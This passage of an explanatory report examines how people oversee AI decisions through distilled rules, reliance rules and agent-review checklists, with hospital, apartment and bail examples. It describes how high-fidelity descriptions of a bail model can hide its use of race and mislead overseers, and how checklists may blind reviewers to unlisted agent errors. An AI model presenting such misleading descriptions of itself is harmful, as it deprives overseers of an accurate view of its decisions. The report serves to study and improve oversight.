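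Participants also marked statements in the explanations that they thought were false. The study is too small to establish Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that people can't reliably detect invented statements. The odds that someone marked an explanation as containing an error were 1.6 times as high when it did contain one, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 10, so people could be useless at the task or quite good at it.

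This study shows that people can predict an agent better with a description derived from a distilled tree. Like the Pac-Man studies, it doesn't separate cases in which the tree and the agent would choose different moves. It also doesn't show whether people would notice a mistake or a malfunction, because participants only predicted what the agent would do next and were not asked to judge whether that was the right move.

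### Rules for when to rely on an AI

Some rules, like the earlier one about beta blockers, tell people when to rely on the AI rather than how to reproduce its decisions. For the apartment model, a copying rule would be "Add $350,000 for each bathroom", and a reliance rule would be "If there are more bathrooms than bedrooms, set the price yourself". The reliance rule is shorter than the formula, requires no arithmetic and addresses the mistake that people missed. The warning text in the fourth apartment experiment was similar, but it only flagged the apartments and left people to decide what to do.

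*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to learn such rules from data. An algorithm looks for groups of similar cases in which people should change how they use the AI, and a language model describes each group in words. People then learn the rules in a training session. In experiments on recognizing objects in images and answering questions, this approach could make people and AI more accurate together.

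To see where such a gain comes from, suppose the hospital's AI makes the right decision for 95% of patients who don't take beta blockers but only 60% of those who do. Nurses are right for 80% of both groups. Of 1,000 patients, 100 take beta blockers.

| How nurses decide | Right decisions per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|
| Without the AI | 800 |
| Always as the AI recommends, or by a perfect copy of it | 915 |
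| As the AI recommends, except for patients on beta blockers | 935 |
| The same, but nurses also ignore the AI for 200 other patients | 905 |

The reliance rule adds 20 right decisions, but the last row shows how it can backfire. A nurse who learns that the AI is unreliable for some patients may start to doubt it for others, and each patient for whom nurses needlessly ignore it reduces the number of right decisions by 0.15 on average. If this happens with more than about 133 patients, the rule leads to fewer right decisions overall. An experiment on such rules should therefore measure what people do in cases the rule doesn't mention as well as in those it does.

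Training makes the results harder to interpret, because people who practice with an AI and see the right answers may learn its weaknesses without any rules. To show that the rules help, an experiment has to compare people who learn them with people who get the same practice and feedback without them. For rules meant to be used under time pressure, it should also include people who first see them on the job, since many overseers won't have trained recently.

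Reliance rules also go out of date. "Ignore a 'wait' for patients on beta blockers" is good advice only until the developer fixes that weakness. If an update made the AI 95% accurate for these patients too, nurses who followed it for everyone would make 950 right decisions out of 1,000, and nurses who still applied the rule would make 935. A rule that copies the AI also goes out of date, but nurses can notice this by comparing the rule with the AI's decisions. The reliance rule makes the improvement hard to notice, because nurses who follow it ignore the AI in exactly the cases where the improvement would show.

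### Checklists for reviewing language-model agents

Language-model agents now edit files, send messages and make purchases, and people often have to approve these actions one at a time. No published experiment seems to have isolated the effect of giving these reviewers a written rule or a short checklist, such as "Does this action delete anything? Does it send data outside the company? Did the user ask for it?" The studies of apartments and search-and-rescue agents offer only indirect evidence.

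A suitable experiment would show all reviewers the same records of an agent's work, with harmful actions planted among harmless ones. A random half of the reviewers would get the checklist, and all of them would get the same amount of time, so that extra time couldn't explain any benefit. The researchers would also need to count how often reviewers block harmless actions, because a reviewer could catch every harmful action by blocking everything.

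The planted errors should include some that the checklist doesn't cover. The apartment experiments suggest that giving people something to read can distract them from an oddity in plain view, so a checklist might help reviewers catch the errors it lists but make them miss more of the others. If nobody thought to list an agent's most serious mistakes, the checklist could make oversight worse even if reviewers catch more errors overall.

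Such an experiment also has to be fairly large. If reviewers catch half of the harmful actions without a checklist and 60% with one, researchers would need nearly 400 reviewers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming each reviewer sees one harmful action. Showing each reviewer several harmful actions would reduce that number, but studies with 30 or 50 participants could easily miss a benefit or harm of this size.

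## Faithful-looking rules that hide what a bail model uses

Unlike the apartment formula, a rule distilled from a neural network is only a copy of the model. It can agree with the network almost everywhere and still misrepresent how the network decides. In *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2020), most law students who read one description of a bail model, with a fidelity of 98.2%, said they would trust the model, but hardly anyone who saw the model itself did.

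### Four views of one bail model

The study had 47 participants, all law students. Sixteen said they knew bail decisions in depth, and the other 31 were at least somewhat familiar with them. Lakkaraju and Bastani first showed them the 37 facts on record about each defendant and asked which ones a bail model should use or leave out. Race and gender were by far the most common choices to leave out. Participants most wanted the model to use previous jail time and missed court dates.

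The model in the study used race and gender and ignored the other two facts. It rated defendants as risky if it predicted they would flee or commit a new crime, and not risky otherwise. About 83% of its ratings were correct. The model was itself a short list of if-then rules, so the researchers could show it to some participants and measure how many trusted it when they knew how it worked.

In the main test, 41 of the students saw either the model or one of three descriptions of it, chosen at random. They then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

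| What people saw | Fidelity | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail time and missed court dates | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| Description 1 | 98.9% | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Description 2 | 97.3% | No | No | 70% |
| Description 3 | 98.2% | No | Yes | 88% |

The three descriptions were about equally faithful, so fidelity can't explain the differences in trust. People's written reasons suggest they mainly looked for race and gender. Each group had only about ten people, so the difference between 70% and 88% could easily be due to chance, but the difference between 9.1% and 88% is far too large for that.

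Participants were misled even though they could take as long as they liked and the researchers had warned them that the descriptions showed correlations rather than causes. Description 3 had eight rules and the model had only six, so anyone with access to the model could have read the model itself with less effort.

The remaining six students could ask for different descriptions of the model, such as one showing how it treated defendants of different races. Only one trusted the model. Six people is a very small sample, but the result is close to that of the group who saw the model.

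The study measured what people said they would do, and the researchers had designed the model to be objectionable. It therefore shows that high-fidelity rules can mislead people, but not how often ordinary distilled rules do.

### Same decisions, different reasons

Fidelity measures how often the rule and the model make the same decision, not whether they reach it the same way. Suppose everyone who lives north of a river has a phone number starting with 4, and nobody else does. A model that decides by which side of the river people live on and a rule that decides by phone number would then make the same decision about everyone. The rule would have a fidelity of 100%, but its readers would conclude that where people live plays no part in the model's decisions. Court records contain no perfect substitute for race, but several facts that correlate with it can together come close.

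A description can also make the opposite error and include a factor the model doesn't use. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a formula that included race and concluded that the score depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which correlate with race. She suggests calling such approximations "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

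Even an accurate description can leave people unaware of a bias. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) had 350 people judge loan applications with advice from a model biased against women. One version of the model used the applicant's gender, and another used the applicant's university, which could be a women's college. Some participants also saw a chart, based on the model's weights, showing how much each fact had contributed to the advice.

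The chart helped people recognize the model as unfair when it listed gender, but not when it listed only the university. In both versions, people who saw the chart approved fewer women than people who didn't. In a second round, the researchers told some participants that the model was biased and which colleges were associated with women. Those who also saw the chart were more likely to notice the unfairness and approved more women. Participants given the information without the chart noticed the unfairness but made about the same decisions as before. An overseer may therefore need to know what inputs a model uses and what those inputs stand in for.

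### Ninety-eight agreements in 100

A rule can also mislead even if nobody has hidden anything. Suppose 100 people come to the imaginary hospital with headaches in an ordinary week, 98 with harmless headaches and two with carbon monoxide poisoning. A fingertip oxygen sensor can't detect this poisoning, because it reads blood that carries carbon monoxide as if it carried oxygen. The AI has learned to call a doctor when several people from the same address arrive with headaches. The triage checklist distilled from it covers only oxygen, blood pressure and confusion, so all 100 patients wait.

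The checklist agrees with the AI about the 98 harmless cases and disagrees about the two dangerous ones, so its fidelity is 98%. A test on 100 random patients would have a 13% chance of including no one with poisoning, in which case the analyst would report a fidelity of 100%.

Now suppose a winter storm cuts the power, and people run generators indoors. Of the next 100 patients with headaches, 20 have carbon monoxide poisoning.

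| | Ordinary week | Power cut |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless headaches | 98 | 80 |
| Carbon monoxide poisoning | 2 | 20 |
| Fidelity of the checklist | 98% | 80% |
| Poisoned patients left waiting under the checklist | 2 | 20 |

The AI and the checklist are the same as before, and only the patients have changed. In general, if $q_g$ is the share of cases of kind $g$ and $F_g$ is the fidelity within that kind, the overall fidelity is

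$$F=\sum_g q_g F_g.$$

Here $F_g$ is 1 for harmless headaches and 0 for poisoning. An overseer can work out the fidelity for any mix of these cases from the two figures, but not from the 98% alone.

The high average could even make the nurse distrust the AI. In this example, the AI is right whenever it disagrees with the rule. But a nurse who has seen them agree 98 times in 100 may well take the AI's sudden call for a doctor as a glitch.

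### Must a simpler stand-in be wrong?

Rudin argues that people shouldn't use such stand-ins for important decisions at all. Her argument runs as follows:

1. An explanation of a complex model is a second, simpler model that copies most of its decisions.
2. If the copy were always right about the original, it could replace the original, and nobody would need the original.
3. So as long as people need the original, the copy must be wrong somewhere.
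4. People can't tell in which cases the copy is wrong.
5. They therefore can't trust the copy, or the original that they know only through the copy.
6. A model that people can read directly usually performs about as well, so people should use one instead.

The first three steps are sound if "right" means making the same decisions as the original. Rao's complexity gap theorem likewise guarantees that a simple enough copy will disagree with the original at least once. But Rudin also points out that a copy can make the same decisions for different reasons, so the copy in step 2 could replace the original without explaining it.

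Step 4 is weaker, because people can sometimes find out where a copy fails. In the headache example, a test on poisoned patients would reveal the failure. Step 5 doesn't follow for everyone, since a doctor may trust an AI for its record with patients without ever reading an explanation of it.

Step 6 depends on the task. Rudin reports that three if-then rules about age and past crimes predict new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 facts. The two-fact bail score did almost as well as a random forest, though Jung and colleagues fitted it to court outcomes rather than to an AI's outputs. But on LunarLander, small decision trees did far worse than a neural network, even when researchers trained the trees directly on the task.

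### Useful distortions and deceptive ones

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, replies that being wrong somewhere isn't enough to make an explanation bad, because scientists routinely use false simplifications. For example, the ideal gas law treats gas particles as if they didn't interact. They do, but at low pressure and high temperature this hardly affects how pressure, volume and temperature are related. Leaving out the interactions makes it clear which factors matter. Philosophers call such a deliberate distortion an idealization.

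Sullivan contrasts the gas law with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 kilometers, while nitrogen from farms could travel much farther. It therefore overstated farms' share of the pollution, and the Dutch health institute later dropped the assumption. The gas law also contains falsehoods, but the nitrogen model's false assumption distorted what people wanted to learn from the model.

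Sullivan therefore starts from the purpose of an AI explanation and then looks for a test that suits it. One possible test is fidelity, which measures whether the explanation and the model give the same output for every input. Another is to remove from the model's inputs the facts that the explanation treats as irrelevant and see whether the decision stays the same. Description 3 of the bail model nearly passes the first test, but it should fail the second, because the model's rules depend on race.

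Sullivan also requires that users know an explanation's limits. Physicists know when the gas law stops working, but people reading an explanation of an AI may not know when that explanation does. Sullivan finds that several popular explanation methods often fail these standards, so her reply to Rudin doesn't defend the explanations people use today.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) adds that a readable model is itself a simplification of the world. This is true, but it doesn't remove Rudin's worry, because people who read such a model can see exactly how it decides, even when it is wrong about defendants.

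### A fallback rule and an audit rule

If the hospital keeps the triage checklist for times when the AI is down, Rudin's first three steps are harmless, because a fallback doesn't have to agree with the AI as long as patients do well. She could still ask why the hospital needs the AI if the checklist is good enough. The answer depends on the compression loss, which a hospital might accept for an hour but not for a year.

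Sullivan's approach also doesn't require the fallback to use the AI's reasons, because the fallback is meant to treat patients. But the checklist has to work in the conditions where people will use it. The power cut that fills the waiting room with poisoned patients may also shut down the AI. The hospital would then be relying on the checklist in the same week that it fails 20 patients in 100, and a test in ordinary weeks would not have revealed this problem.

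Suppose a court uses a distilled rule to audit a bail model for racial bias. The court wants to know what the model relies on, and description 3 distorts this. Rudin and Sullivan would agree that the description fails, despite its 98.2% fidelity. But Rudin would replace the model with a readable one, while Sullivan's approach leaves room for a better description if its makers can show that it passes a suitable test.

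An auditor shouldn't accept a description just because it sounds plausible. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) acknowledges research in which explanation methods produced reassuring explanations even for untrained models. If the auditor can query the model, they can change only the defendant's race and see whether the decision changes. This check can't rule out bias through a correlated fact, such as the women's colleges in the loan experiment.

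### Fidelity by group and in dangerous cases

An overseer can ask for fidelity figures broken down by group. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues calculated them for four sets of records in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022). In data on law students, they distilled a small decision tree from a neural network that predicted who would pass the bar exam. The tree's fidelity for the worst-served racial group was 11.5 percentage points below the average. In data on criminal defendants, the gap was 0.9 points. The group with the lowest fidelity wasn't always a minority, so an overseer can't guess which group to check. Giving each group equal weight in the training records didn't reliably close the gaps.

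Equal fidelity isn't enough for a bias audit, because the direction of the errors matters too. Let $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ be the shares of groups A and B that the AI releases, and $\rho_A$ and $\rho_B$ the shares released under the rule. Balagopalan and colleagues prove a result that amounts to

$$(\rho_A-\rho_B)-(\pi_A-\pi_B)=(\rho_A-\pi_A)-(\rho_B-\pi_B).$$

The left side is how far the rule misstates the difference between the groups. Suppose the AI releases 70% of both groups. The rule disagrees with the AI about 10% of each group, and in those cases it always releases people in A and detains people in B. Fidelity is 90% in both groups, yet the rule releases 80% of A and 60% of B. An auditor examining the rule would see a 20-point difference that the AI doesn't produce.

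Overseers should also ask for a separate fidelity figure for the cases where a mistake would do the most harm, since the headache checklist's failure on poisoned patients did not show in its overall figure.

### Tests on unfamiliar cases

A rule may also lose fidelity when people use it in a new place. Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, distilled neural networks into sets of rules using records from one place, then measured the rules' fidelity on records from another. They compared an ordinary method with one designed to handle such changes.

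| What the network predicted | Ordinary rules: first place / second place | Prepared rules: first place / second place |
|---|---|---|
| New crimes on bail (two states) | 75% / 59% | 64% / 61% |
| Graduating on time (two school districts) | 66% / 51% | 65% / 63% |
| Diabetes (two counties) | 79% / 61% | 73% / 69% |

A coin flip would match a yes/no model half the time, so the ordinary rules were of little use for predicting the network in the second school district. The prepared rules matched less often at first but did better than the ordinary rules after the move in all three cases.

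The method looks for the rule with the best worst-case fidelity:

$$\hat\rho=\arg\max_{\rho}\ \min_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \Pr_{s\sim D_\delta}\left[\rho(s)=\pi(s)\right].$$

Here $D_\delta$ is the original mix of cases after a shift $\delta$, and $\Delta$ contains shifts that change a few facts by limited amounts. Including these shifts also helps with correlated facts. If phone numbers change while people stay in the same homes, a rule based on phone numbers stops matching a model based on neighborhood, while a rule based on neighborhood still matches it.

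Lakkaraju and colleagues checked this on a bail model that was itself a set of readable rules. The new method's descriptions shared about 6.2 rules with the model, compared with 4.4 for the ordinary method. Another version of the method used several sets of rules, which raised fidelity to 82% in the first state and 77% in the second. To choose between the sets, someone has to find the reference defendant most similar to the current one, which would be hard to do by hand.

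A simplified copy can make a model look worse or better than it is. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) simplified the inner workings of small language models trained to match brackets. One copy made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns but often disagreed with it on new ones, where the original was still almost perfect. Another copy did slightly better than the original on brackets nested more deeply than in training.

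Sometimes no records of unusual cases exist. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained hundreds of small models on tasks where several rules fit the familiar data perfectly but differ on new data. They could predict which rule a model would follow on new data from the parts of the input it drew on for familiar data. These were simple artificial tasks, so the approach may not work as well for a hospital's AI. *Position* (2026) recommends tests that break misleading correlations but leave the supposed mechanism intact, as in the phone-number example.

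### A stated range and a way out

The PERC rule, which has clear limits on when it applies, already helps doctors decide which patients need no tests for a blood clot in the lungs. A patient must meet eight conditions, such as being under 50, having a pulse below 100 and never having had a clot. The rule applies only if the doctor thinks a clot is unlikely, with a probability below 15%. As *Diagnosis of Pulmonary Embolism* explains, the rule can't exclude a clot in a patient who fails even one condition, though that patient may still not have one. The doctor then has to use other tests.

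*PERC rule to exclude the diagnosis of pulmonary embolism* (Freund, Rousseau and colleagues, 2015) describes what happened when researchers applied the rule beyond the low-risk patients it was meant for. In the original US study of low-risk patients, 1.4% of those who met all eight conditions had a clot. In two European studies that included people at moderate and high risk, the figures were 5.4% and 6.7%. Clots were also more common among the European patients overall, and the researchers had reconstructed the eight answers from old records, which may have added errors. Two later European studies kept to low-risk patients and found clots in 0% and 0.5% of those the rule cleared.

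*Recent advances in understanding, diagnosing and treating venous thrombosis* reports that the rule has a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 22%. If both stay the same, the risk of a clot in a patient the rule clears depends only on how common clots are, so the mix of patients alone can change that risk a lot.

| Patients with a clot | Cleared patients who have a clot |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7% |
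| 10% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 3.3% |
| 30% | 5.5% |

Doctors generally accept a miss rate of up to about 3%, so the rule is acceptable in the first two rows but not in the last two.

PERC was derived from patient outcomes, but a rule distilled from an AI could have the same two safeguards. The headache checklist could begin with "If anyone else in the patient's building feels ill, do not use this list. Call a doctor." If this check identifies every poisoned patient and no one else, the list covers 98 of 100 patients in an ordinary week and 80 during the power cut, and it agrees with the AI on every patient it covers.

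Someone has to think of the exit before the emergency, and the nurse has to recognize when it applies. PERC leaves the first judgement to a doctor who has examined many patients with chest pain. An overseer with less experience would need a question with an obvious answer. The nurse also has to stop at the exit even when the waiting room is full, and none of these studies tested whether people do that under time pressure.
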